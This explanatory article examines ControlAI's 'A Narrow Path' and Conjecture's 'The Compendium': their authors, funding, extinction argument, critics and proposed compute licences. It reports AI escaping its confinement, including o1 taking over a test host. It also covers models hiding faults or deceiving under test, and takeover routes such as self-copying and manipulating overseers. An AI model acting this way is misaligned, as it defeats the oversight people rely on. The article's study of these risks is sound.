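# "A Narrow Path" and "The Compendium": the arguments, the proposals and their authors

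## The two documents, their authors and the ideas they rely on

*A Narrow Path* and *The Compendium* are linked documents about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), both published in October 2024. *The Compendium* was written by five people, mainly from Conjecture, an AI company in London. It argues that companies are racing to build AI that matches and then surpasses people, and that this race leads to human extinction. To prevent this, *A Narrow Path* proposes that governments block AI that surpasses people for at least 20 years, first by national law and then by treaty. It was written by staff of ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, is an author of both documents.

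### Publication and readers

*A Narrow Path*, which proposes a plan, appeared before *The Compendium*, which describes the problem. A link to *A Narrow Path* was posted on 2 October 2024 on the EA Forum (2024), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Miotti, Kasten and Bilge (2024) announced the plan themselves on 7 October, in a forum post with the same title. *The Compendium* followed on 31 October, according to the date on its announcement in the archive of LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place.

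"A Narrow Path" is for policymakers. Miotti and colleagues take the danger of extinction as given and ask what would deal with it for at least 20 years without one country imposing its will on the rest. Their plan has three phases. Phase 0 (Safety) consists of laws and institutions that countries could set up immediately. Phase 1 (Stability) adds international bodies so that the laws survive rivalry between states. Phase 2 (Flourishing) is a scientific programme meant to make powerful AI controllable. Miotti and colleagues said they had found no other plan that tried to cover the whole problem.

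Leahy, Alfour and colleagues wrote *The Compendium* for a wider audience, including people with no technical training or prior knowledge of AI, and each section can be read on its own. An event notice on Meetup that November described it as the larger picture behind the plan in *A Narrow Path*, which is a fair description. Readers who doubt its account of the danger have little reason to accept a 20-year prohibition, which would also forgo whatever good the prohibited AI might do. Even readers who accept that account can still think the plan unworkable.

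Leahy and colleagues called *The Compendium* a "living document", and they soon revised it in response to readers. One reader noticed that a passage on falling costs compared the $43,000 needed to train the full-sized GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019, with the $20 needed to train a version less than a tenth as large. The authors corrected it. By the same reader's estimate, the cost of training the full-sized model had still fallen to about $250. They also withdrew a claim that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips due later in 2024 would be the first of its size, after a reader pointed out that Elon Musk's company xAI had been running one since September. But when a reader objected to the hostile language of the prologue, they replied that they had chosen it on purpose and would wait to see whether it put people off.

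### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A single system would qualify if it could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software as well as the employees who now do those jobs. Leahy and colleagues first define AGI as intelligence that exceeds that of humans, and a few paragraphs later as AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer. Their argument needs only the second, less demanding definition, because an AI that can do everything a person does on a computer can also do AI research, and they expect rapid further progress to follow.

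Superintelligence is AI more capable than any human, or than all humans together, across general tasks. It would be as far ahead of people in science, strategy and persuasion as chess programs already are in chess. ControlAI has since changed its definition from one based on capability to one based on power. *Superintelligent AI*, on the group's website, defines the term as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Power is harder to test for because it depends partly on the machines, money and permissions that people give a system, and a laboratory can't measure these by testing the system itself.

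Alignment is the work of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its makers or users intend. For example, if a programmer asks an AI to fix a program that fails its tests, an aligned system repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests, so that none fail but the program is still broken.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI. Engineers measure training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A commenter on the announcement of *The Compendium* put the largest version of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A person doing one sum every second would need more than a billion billion years to match it. Compute matters to both documents because of how developers make modern AI. They feed a network enormous amounts of data, and its abilities develop as it adjusts, without engineers writing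 them out line by line. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* argues that progress now depends on chips, electricity and data, and no longer on scientific insight. If that is right, money alone can buy more capable AI, which the authors find alarming, but regulators also have something they can measure.

### ControlAI and Conjecture

Conjecture is the older of the two organisations. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and Sid Black founded it in 2022 with money from private investors. Clearer Thinking's podcast page *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) calls it an alignment company that works on making AI "boundable and corrigible". Engineers can state in advance what a boundable system will be unable to do, and a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Conjecture's main idea for achieving this was "cognitive emulation", which meant building AI that reasons in steps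 resembling human thought, so that a person can follow and check them. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, says the company also set out to make this kind of AI commercially viable.

ControlAI began in 2023. Longterm Wiki says it "emerged from Conjecture". The site is a weak source, but Miotti's career supports the claim, since he worked on policy at Conjecture before founding the group. The podcast notes for *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* list ControlAI's slogans in late 2024 as control of deepfakes (faked images, video or voices of real people), control of scaling (training ever larger models) and control of foundation models (general-purpose systems on which companies build other products). By 2026 the group had narrowed its public message to prohibiting superintelligence.

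According to ControlAI's *About Us*, the group drafts bills, briefs politicians, and makes videos and other campaign material. Its two legal bodies are a British company limited by guarantee (a form without shareholders that many non-profits use) and an American 501(c)(4) (a tax category for "social welfare" organisations). US law lets such organisations lobby far more freely than charities can, and does not require them to publish their donors' names.

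As a result, little is public about who funds the campaign. The best record is the German federal parliament's register of lobbyists (Bundestag, 2026), which ControlAI's Washington office joined in January 2026. The office reported between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations for February to December 2025. One donor, Secure Future Research, gave an amount in that same range with no conditions on its use, so it supplied at least nine-tenths of the total. The entry does not name the people behind Secure Future Research. These donations cannot be the group's whole budget, since they would cover perhaps two salaries and ControlAI's staff page lists nine people. The rest presumably went to the British company, whose backers are not in the German register. Longterm Wiki found no major funders that ControlAI had disclosed, and reported that the group was trying to raise £1 million around the turn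 of 2026.

Conjecture's commercial interest is easier to see. The company hoped to sell AI whose limits its makers can state beforehand. A law requiring this of everyone would fall hardest on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train ever larger general systems and cannot give that assurance, and it would make Conjecture's approach more valuable. *The Compendium*, which was partly written by people who ran Conjecture, accuses these rivals of cutting corners on safety and undermining regulation.

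That does not settle whether the accusations are true, and Leahy seems to have held his view before he stood to gain from the plan. By June 2023, more than a year before either document appeared, he was publicly warning of a near-term threat to human existence. The stronger reason for caution is that the documents share an author and an institutional origin, so when one cites the other, it isn't independent support.

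### The authors

Leahy is the best known of them. Before Conjecture he founded and led EleutherAI, which Clearer Thinking called the largest online community devoted to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its volunteers trained such models and gave them away, including GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, while OpenAI offered its strongest model only through a paid service. Leahy thus helped to spread a technology that he now wants governments to stop from growing further. After *The Compendium* came out he became its chief spokesman, beginning with a long interview on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the same risks (*Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, 2024). By June 2026 he was campaigning for ControlAI.

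Leahy's co-founder, Alfour, joined him in March 2025 for another podcast episode, *The Compendium - Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour* (2025), where both appeared as Conjecture researchers. Chris Scammell was Conjecture's chief operating officer when *The Compendium* came out. Adam Shimi had worked on alignment research at the company, and ControlAI's staff page now lists him as a policy researcher. Two of the four *Compendium* authors from Conjecture, Leahy and Shimi, later worked for ControlAI.

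Miotti laid much of the groundwork for the plan a year earlier, in two 2023 papers. In "Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)", Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a single international institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI, while member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else. They exempted narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, and said they were not addressing whether the moratorium was politically feasible. In "Taking control", Miotti and a co-author kept the consortium and added a worldwide cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model. Developers would also have to give positive evidence of safety before running dangerous experiments, whereas usually a regulator must show that a system is dangerous in order to stop it.

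*A Narrow Path* reuses all of these ideas. The consortium becomes GUARD, the joint international laboratory of Phase 1, and the demand for evidence becomes the "safety justification", a documented case that a system will stay within safe limits. Other people working on treaties also cite the two papers, which appear together in a footnote in the forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out*. The 2024 plan mainly adds an order of steps and a set of national laws to come before any treaty.

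Miotti still leads ControlAI, and its official biography, *Andrea Miotti*, lists Miotti as founder and chief executive. The German register lists Miotti as ControlAI's only lobbyist in Germany. Miotti signed the October announcement with Tolga Bilge, a policy researcher at ControlAI, and Dave Kasten. The three wrote the plan with James Newport.

### The London Futurists webinar

On 9 November 2024, nine days after *The Compendium* appeared, Scammell and Miotti took questions on both documents in a public webinar held by London Futurists, a discussion group. The other panellists were Robert Whitfield, chair of trustees at One World Trust; Mariana Todorova of the Millennium Project, a network that studies the future; and Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj. The discussion ran so long that most audience questions went unanswered. Three days later the chair, Wood (2024), published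 18 of them in *The Narrow Path*, with written replies to some.

Several questioners doubted the politics more than the science. One asked why the plan would give major states a veto on the board overseeing its international phase, arguing that in 1946 the veto had blocked the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Whitfield replied that states could agree on a treaty with vetoes much faster than on one without, and suggested a quick treaty to secure the initial halt, followed by a stricter one for the long term. Under this approach, a single government could still block enforcement until the second treaty took effect.

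Another questioner asked whether AI might hit a ceiling because it has only human writing to learn from. Scammell answered that people and AI can both produce more training data. Chess programs have gone far beyond human skill, and humanity as a whole is much smarter than any one person and much more capable than it was thousands of years ago. Scammell granted that nobody knows whether a ceiling exists, but thought one near the human level unlikely, and added that "we shouldn't expect a ceiling to keep us safe". These comparisons are good evidence that human ability is no natural limit, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast a machine could pass it, which *The Compendium*'s forecast depends on heavily.

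## The Compendium's case that the race to AGI leads to extinction

How fast machines could pass people is one step in a longer argument, which Leahy and colleagues spread over several chapters of *The Compendium*. It has five premises:

1. Engineers grow modern AI by training it and do not write it, so they cannot inspect it or predict what it will be able to do.
2. Intelligence has no ceiling at the human level, and AGI would build its own successors.
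3. No one knows how to control a system far more capable than people.
4. Such a system, pursuing aims of its own, would displace people without malice.
5. Companies are racing to build it, so someone will succeed before anyone learns to control it.

The authors conclude that humanity will die out unless it stops the race.

### Grown, not written

Leahy explained the first step on the Future of Life Institute's podcast using the example of Oracle's database software. According to a former employee, it had about 20 million lines of code and thousands of interacting switches. After every small change, engineers ran millions of tests, which took days, and then fixed the thousands of failures. Ordinary software stops improving once nobody can manage it. A neural network has no such limit, because developers can make it more capable by adding data and chips even if they don't understand it. They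 also can't test its parts one by one, as they would test the functions of a program.

Developers can use "scaling laws" to predict only how well a finished model will predict text, based on the size of its training run. Leahy thinks these formulas are useful for budgeting but says nobody can use them to work out how large a model must be to drive a car. He compares them to the way Victorian naturalists sorted animals by appearance before anyone knew about genes.

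The claim that engineers cannot inspect a network now looks too strong in light of later research. Nick Cammarata (October 2026), in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The standard view had been that neurons mix unrelated concepts. *The Compendium* partly answers this by arguing that even a complete understanding of a language model would not explain most work at the frontier, just as neuroscience does not explain how a company works. The comparison is a good one, because an auditor with a list of every employee's duties would know a lot about a firm but not what it will do next year. The claim about prediction holds up better than the one about inspection.

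### From AGI to superintelligence

Leahy thinks of intelligence as a collection of smaller tasks and nothing more. Running a company, for example, means talking to people, reasoning about products, making decisions and writing things down, and AI keeps getting better at all of these. Once it can also do AI research, its owners can copy it onto as many chips as they have, run it faster than a human can think, and pass on what one copy learns to all the others. Leahy expects superintelligence to follow within about six months.

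The companies he accuses largely agree that AI capabilities need not stop at human level. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2025 that they saw no fundamental obstacle that would limit current methods to that level.

The case for the timetable is weaker. Leahy's interviewer, Gus Docker, recalled deciding at 18 not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close, and asked whether AI might also stall just short of being reliable enough to use. Leahy answered that when progress is exponential, a field that is halfway there has only one doubling to go. That is true, but it assumes that progress stays exponential to the end and that somebody can locate the halfway mark. Leahy himself says there is no science for determining how much intelligence a task requires, so the figure of six months is a guess.

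He also expects the first AGI to be inefficient, using perhaps a billion times more resources than it needs. Its owners would therefore struggle to run millions of copies, although the copies they could run would have plenty to improve. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, with people still directing much of it. This supports the idea that AI will help build its successors, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly those successors would surpass people.

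### Why control would fail

Companies train chatbots partly by rewarding answers they like and penalising ones they don't. Leahy objects that this also rewards a system for merely appearing to behave, much as a dog that has had breakfast learns to beg for another from the next person to get up. He is happy to use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, at its present level of reliability, but would not put an equally unreliable system in charge of an army or a government. He does not think improving chatbots will lead to a way of controlling superintelligence, and compares it to building longer ladders to reach the moon.

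Readers on LessWrong argued over whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Three studies from October 2024, one of them co-written by a reader in the discussion, found that chat models trained to refuse harmful requests would often carry them out when given the tools to act. Another reader pointed out that one version of Claude had still refused in 85% of cases. The exchange ended in partial agreement that some smarter models do better but that a gap remains. These results are evidence against relying on feedback alone, but also against The Compendium's claim that training on feedback only teaches a system to hide its faults.

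Leahy accepts that people could solve alignment step by step. Developers would have to stop after each model until they fully understood it, then take the smallest safe step to the next. He says they now take the largest step they think they can get away with, and that people who make explosives this way get killed.

*The Compendium* adds that it is hard to decide whose aims the system should pursue, because cultures and religions disagree about what is moral. One reader suggested training AI to follow a constitution that includes procedures for settling conflicts and making amendments. Engineers would then not have to settle moral philosophy first, but they would still need to make the system obey the constitution, which Leahy doubts they can do.

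### Extinction without malice

People have driven many species to extinction without hating them, by taking the land and food those species lived on. Leahy and colleagues expect superintelligence to treat people the same way. In the 2025 podcast episode *The Compendium*, Leahy and Alfour described the danger as "intelligence domination".

This is the least developed part of the document, and several readers criticized it. One pointed out that the analogy also supports the opposite conclusion, because as people learned more they created nature reserves and began trying to bring back the mammoth. Another observed that generals in most countries have the weapons to seize power but rarely do. A third doubted that a billion copies of an AI could act as one, given how hard it is for human plotters to coordinate and avoid detection. Other readers answered that copies of one model would share nearly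 the same values, which no group of human plotters does. The authors acknowledged that several readers, mostly technical ones, had found the section short on detail, and said they were improving it.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 paper that Alfour and Miotti wrote with Amadori and Behrens, fills in some of the steps by describing several ways to lose control of AI. An AI might copy itself onto hardware that its makers don't control, or manipulate the people who could switch it off. Governments and firms might also gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer manage without AI. Almost any aim requires energy and computing power, so an AI beyond human control would eventually take resources that people need to live, perhaps by covering the planet with data centres.

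That partly answers the point about nature reserves, which exist because some people care about animals. But it doesn't explain why an AI trained on human writing would care so little about people. One forum reader asked why small differences in values should do far more harm as the system grows more powerful, and the extinction argument needs an answer to that question.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have a stake in the debate. They say that critics of their work offer no standard argument and no single text to answer. Leahy and colleagues wrote *The Compendium* to be such a text. But the charge of unfalsifiability does fit one of Leahy's forecasts. He expects a takeover to be mostly confusing, with strange events in markets, politics and technology that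 nobody can explain until it is too late, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against this. The claims about training are easier to check, as the studies of refusals show.

Most of the field considers the danger grave but does not think disaster is nearly certain. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed the leaders and researchers due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. People attend such a summit because they worry about these risks, so the respondents are probably more worried than the field as a whole. But they presumably allowed for governments stepping in, whereas *The Compendium* describes what happens if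 the race continues, so the two positions are closer than they look.

Individual estimates vary far more. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a Wikipedia list in which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the risk at 0%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, above 95%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 10–25%, which includes the risk from deliberate misuse. Such estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the reaction as a panic. Many people would want to stop a technology that had a one in four chance of ending human control of the future. The case for a prohibition can therefore be made without the near certainty that Leahy and colleagues convey.

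### The race and its ideologies

Leahy says money alone cannot explain why companies are trying to build AGI. The Compendium, which he co-wrote, sorts the people involved into five overlapping groups.

| Group | What they want, in Leahy's account | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Utopists | To build AGI first and use it to create a perfect world | Anthropic, many people at OpenAI |
| Big Tech | Power | Microsoft, Google, Amazon |
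| Accelerationists | More technology of every kind, as a good in itself | Libertarians |
| Zealots | AI that replaces humanity | Google's co-founder Larry Page, the AI scientist Richard Sutton |
| Opportunists | Money and influence from the latest trend | People who used to promote blockchain |

Some of these labels rest on little evidence. Leahy classes Page as a zealot because of a story that Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for wanting humans to survive.

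According to the history behind the table, utopists started the race in small companies and turned to Big Tech for money when training became too expensive. The Buddhism and AI Initiative tells much the same story in *Timeline of the AGI Movement*, a 2026 history that draws on both *The Compendium* and a paper that treats AGI as largely a fantasy serving capitalist ends. People who disagree about whether AGI is possible thus agree on how the pursuit began. The *Timeline* also concludes that belief in AGI did not begin as a cover for profit.

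Leahy considers the utopists the most dangerous group, because a perfect future can seem to justify anything done to reach it. He says Big Tech is "more evil, but it's more predictable", which makes it easier to regulate. He also gives little weight to reassurance from people inside the companies, since anyone worried enough to refuse to build AGI would have left.

Leahy's newest worry is the "entente" strategy, under which the United States and its allies would reach powerful AI before China. He accuses Anthropic, the funder Open Philanthropy and parts of the think tank RAND of frightening Washington into a race. He rejects the view, held by many defenders of racing, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He argues that if China builds an AGI that nobody can control, everyone will die, and that building one in America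 too would only make this happen slightly sooner.

This works only if control is bound to fail. If American officials gave their own developers a 40% chance of controlling such a system and Chinese developers a 20% chance, they might choose to race even though they expected their own project would probably end in disaster. Amadori and colleagues find that the wider debate also divides over control. People who expect the winner of the race to dominate the world mostly agree with those who expect extinction about how powerful AI will become, but think its makers will be able to control it.

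Leahy accuses the companies of copying the tobacco industry's approach to regulation. He says they avoid arguing with their critics directly and play for time by calling for more studies, more committees and voluntary commitments, preferably with technical standards they write themselves. His main example is a Senate hearing at which Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning about humanity's survival that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015. Blumenthal assumed that Altman meant the effect on jobs, and by Leahy's account Altman agreed. Altman did answer by talking about jobs, but later in the hearing he said he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world, so the episode is better evidence of evasion than of deceit.

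Anthropic has since slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei (November 2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. A company in the race can evidently choose to wait, although Leahy's account of the incentives makes that look unlikely. But in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'", the AI Futures Project (December 2026) modelled the effect of the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. If that is roughly right, voluntary pauses of this size barely affect the race, which strengthens Leahy's case for binding every company at once.

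### The quarrel with AI safety

Leahy and colleagues also think that most work on AI safety is failing, and that some of it helps the companies. They criticize evaluations, which test what a finished model can do. Leahy objects that these tests examine the model only from outside, by trial and error. *The Compendium* adds that policies built on evaluations reverse the usual burden of proof, because a company may keep going until a test reveals danger, and then everyone argues about whether the model has crossed the line. One reader replied that companies such as Anthropic don't wait for harm, because they define danger levels and safeguards before their models reach those levels. Leahy and colleagues are more convincing when they object that the companies can rewrite these policies themselves.

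The Compendium criticises interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, arguing that developers can use what they learn to build stronger models faster. The same reader found this poorly argued. Interpretability is also the work most likely to address The Compendium's complaint that nobody understands these systems, so dismissing it requires a better reason.

Some people hope that AI will do the alignment research itself. *The Compendium* answers that people would still have to check the results, and compares this to "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins". One reader thought it more likely that good scientists would be checking slightly better ones, with access to their working notes and the ability to test them in extreme situations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a fuller case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, arguing that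 much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual work is harder to check, but automated experimenters could help to test the systems that do it. Whether this works depends partly on the speed of progress. If AI improves gradually, each generation can help people check the next, but a jump to superintelligence within months would leave little time for checking.

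Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to safety is the main alternative to The Compendium's position. DeepMind's researchers accept that AI may go well beyond human ability and that methods with firm theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time, so they rely heavily on rougher methods that they can test and improve now. They try to train a model to behave well, using AI to help people judge its work, and they monitor and restrict the model in case the training fails. Leahy and colleagues also think time is short, but they conclude that everyone should stop. DeepMind's approach makes sense if AGI will be built regardless, though DeepMind is one of the companies working to build it.

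Leahy makes the same complaint about safety advocates who support AGI companies. He says they tell officials in Washington that AI could kill everyone, but say no when the officials ask whether to ban it. Leahy wants to "drive a wedge" between those who would let a careful company build AGI and those who would let no company do it. Supporting the most careful competitor makes sense for someone who believes the others will go ahead anyway. Leahy replies that every competitor says this, and that the belief keeps the race going. He told the Future of Life Institute that he could speak freely because his money doesn't really depend on anyone, which is an odd claim because he heads a company with private investors.

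### The call to citizens

The Compendium asks its readers only to learn about the issue, talk about it publicly and take part in politics. Leahy warns against giving up everything for the cause, which he thinks mostly leads to burnout, and says that most of the useful work is boring. One forum reader found it jarring to be told that this was the most important problem in the world and then that the answer was to post on Twitter and talk to friends. An author replied that they had cut a final section on how such small acts add up because they could not explain it well enough before publication.

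Another reader said that people outside the field find the idea of an AI killing everyone bizarre, and that the introduction should admit how crazy it sounds. Shimi replied that such hedging makes writers seem more uncertain and defensive than they want to be. Shimi may be right about tone, but several readers were asking for a fuller argument, which would not have required hedging.

The complaints about sourcing are more damaging. *The Compendium* accused Anthropic of contradicting its promise not to publish work that would speed up AI when it released Claude. The promise was about publishing research, and the accusation relied on a shortened quotation. A reader supplied the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic explained that it had held Claude back in 2022 and released it once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

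The Compendium also cited doubts about reports of deception by OpenAI's o1 model as an example of people explaining away danger. A reader objected that critics had good reason to doubt the reports, because the tests had prompted the deception to find out whether the model was capable of it. Shimi said that a handful of people had raised the same point, and that the authors would reread the evidence and probably change the wording.

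## Phase 0: how the plan would prohibit superintelligence

Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* is a package of national laws that a country could pass without waiting for a treaty. Miotti and colleagues argue that if governments carry out these laws correctly, they should keep anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years.

### Why 20 years

In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function", meaning that it makes people check something they would otherwise leave vague. Many policy proposals promise only to help somewhat. Once the authors had written down 20 years, they had to ask whether the whole package would hold that long, which Miotti compared to working through a mathematical proof. The figure is a guess at how long governments would need to pass laws, set up international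 institutions and pay for a new science of intelligence, given that governments work slowly and large projects usually overrun. Miotti knows people who think 20 years is too short.

"A Narrow Path" forecasts superintelligence within three to 15 years if nobody intervenes, so its 20-year prohibition would outlast that whole range. But nothing in the plan's reasoning implies that building superintelligence would be safe after 20 years. Miotti agreed with the podcast's host, Gus Docker, that people must first learn to understand and control such systems, however long that takes. The 20-year figure is more useful as a test of the plan's own measures, and some of them do poorly on it.

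### The four conditions

Phase 0 sets four safety conditions and enforces them through six policies, so that if one rule fails, another should still hold. *A Narrow Path* calls this "defense in depth", as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes.

| Condition | What it rules out | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | AI that develops or improves other AI | Prohibition, whatever the system's size |
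| No breakout | AI that can leave the computing environment it was confined to | Prohibition, with outside inspectors |
| No unbounded AI | AI whose capabilities nobody can limit and predict in advance | Safety justification before deployment |
| Limits on general intelligence | AI that surpasses people across general tasks | Outright prohibition, backed by licences |

Miotti considers the rules on self-improvement and breakout necessary for all the others, because an AI that can improve itself or leave its confinement can escape any other limit. Docker suggested that companies would not want their systems to escape anyway. Miotti answered that companies also have an incentive to avoid extinction, and that this incentive has not stopped them.

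### No AIs improving AIs

"A Narrow Path" coins the term "found system" for an AI that developers produce by mathematical optimization instead of writing it by hand. The rule prohibits found systems from improving other found systems. People may still improve AI, and handwritten programs may still optimize other handwritten programs.

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that GPT-4, for example, would not be allowed to help considerably in developing GPT-5, but an AI could transcribe a meeting about GPT-5, and Nvidia could use AI to design chips. An OpenAI engineer who improves the company's models with code from a chatbot is a harder case, and Miotti would leave the details to the courts. The exemption for chips is surprising, since better chips make every later model cheaper to train.

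Under the plan's announcement, one reader objected that this condition wasn't worth including, because it covered few dangers that the other conditions missed and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. Miotti and colleagues replied that the definition of found systems limited the rule to a very small part of all AI activity and spared most harmless software. The response to this was that the rule was still fairly onerous, because nearly every useful AI today, including ChatGPT, runs on numbers found by optimization.

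Most ChatGPT users would not notice the rule. A law firm could still use ChatGPT to draft contracts, because a contract is not a found system. The burden would fall on AI developers. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their current systems to speed up the engineers developing the next ones. If a regulator counted that as considerable help, both companies would have to reorganize their research.

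Miotti described such help as a spectrum, with the danger increasing as companies delegate more of the work to machines they don't understand. A regulator would have to decide where on that spectrum the prohibition begins. An AI that watches a training run and reports faults to an engineer, for example, is hard to place between a transcriber and a researcher.

The complaint that the rule covers few extra dangers now looks weak, because Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes automated research inside AI companies as a leading hypothesis about how people could lose control of AI. The complaint about unpopularity has become stronger, because the same automation gives the companies more to lose. ControlAI also broadened the rule when it took the plan to lawmakers. Its 2025 brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would prohibit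 AI that improves any other AI, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" means the prohibition also covers improving handwritten AI, which the plan's definition of found systems was meant to exclude.

### Breakout

Miotti expected AIs to start breaking out of their environments soon, but was surprised by a small case that OpenAI reported in September 2024, just before the plan appeared. OpenAI had given its o1 model a computer security puzzle that was broken. The model gained control of the machine hosting the test, started a fresh environment and solved the puzzle there. It got past one layer of confinement but never left the server. People disagree about whether this was a breakout. Miotti wants outside inspectors to settle such questions because the company has an interest in the answer.

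Other cases could be just as disputed. Suppose a company tests a model in what should be a closed simulation but mistakenly leaves it connected to the internet, and the model gets into a real outside system. The company could argue that the model did not break out, since it was already connected to the internet. ControlAI's brief covers most such cases because it also prohibits access to external systems or networks, even with authorisation, if the regulator considers the degree or scope of that access unsafe.

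A harder problem is that the rule applies to what an AI can do, which developers often learn only by testing it after training. Miotti would put the burden of proof on the company, which would have to show that it was not building such models on purpose. If it found a prohibited ability, it would have to remove or constrain it, and give up the model if it could not. This gives companies a reason to test carefully but also to avoid looking very hard, so inspectors would need to run their own tests.

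### Unbounded AI

Miotti wants AI developers to be able to say, before they build a system, what it will be unable to do, just as engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before anyone builds it. This is easy for some narrow systems. A network that looks for cancer in scans takes in images and outputs text, and it can't hack anything if nobody connects it to tools that run code. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely powerful, but only at that task.

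A developer would have to present such an argument before deployment, as a safety justification. Miotti thinks general systems could pass too. For example, a company might show that its model had never seen any chemical data and could not have worked out the chemistry from the rest of its training. But he also told the Future of Life Institute that nobody has yet bounded a general system. On a strict reading, the condition would keep every leading chatbot off the market until its maker could bound it.

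The 2025 brief is more lenient. In it, ControlAI asks for robust arguments that an AI "won't use the capabilities of concern", so a model may have a dangerous ability if safeguards reliably stop it from using that ability. Today's companies could at least try to make that argument, but tests alone would not be enough to support it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note that small changes to a test's wording can significantly change the result, and that nobody can anticipate every way an AI could cause harm. They cite the British government's AI safety institute, which has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. This is awkward for ControlAI, which wants such institutes to become the regulators.

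### Licences and thresholds

Miotti would prefer to measure intelligence directly, find the level at which an AI could overpower people and stop well short of it. Nobody knows how to do that, so the plan uses compute as the main substitute. ControlAI describes three licences:

- **Training licence.** A developer needs one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and must have a plan for reducing risks and shutting down a system that proves too dangerous.
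- **Compute licence.** Cloud providers and data centres need one above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- **Application licence.** A developer needs one to build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the application does not make the model significantly more capable.

A common approximation shows which models need a training licence:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

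Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 63% of the threshold, so the model needs no training licence. A model with 400 billion parameters takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same data and does need one. The developer of the smaller model could train it on almost 24 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

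The 2024 plan almost certainly has the same threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, including one under Miotti's name that would regulate training above 10²⁵ FLOP and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP and data centres above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. These figures differ from those Miotti proposed with Akash Wasil in 2023, which, according to Scholefield and colleagues, were 10²¹ FLOP for regulation and 10²⁴ FLOP for work reserved to an international consortium.

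Miotti's threshold for regulation thus rose ten-thousandfold in about a year. It now matches the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which classifies general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. The plan is still much stricter than the Act, because it would require developers to get a licence before training such a model.

The limits on data centres are meant to gain time. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. One running at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would take just as long to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Miotti compares this delay to the time a country would need to make a nuclear weapon after breaking its commitments, during which inspectors could notice the breach.

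At least one data centre already exceeded the proposed cap in 2024, though Miotti calls the cap "pretty high". Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of that time, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so about 10,000 of them would reach the cap. xAI was already running a cluster of 100,000 chips, around ten times the limit. Leading developers would also soon reach the cap on training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times over 14 years, which works out at about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, the leading developers would go from the licence threshold to the prohibition in three years.

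### What compute limits miss

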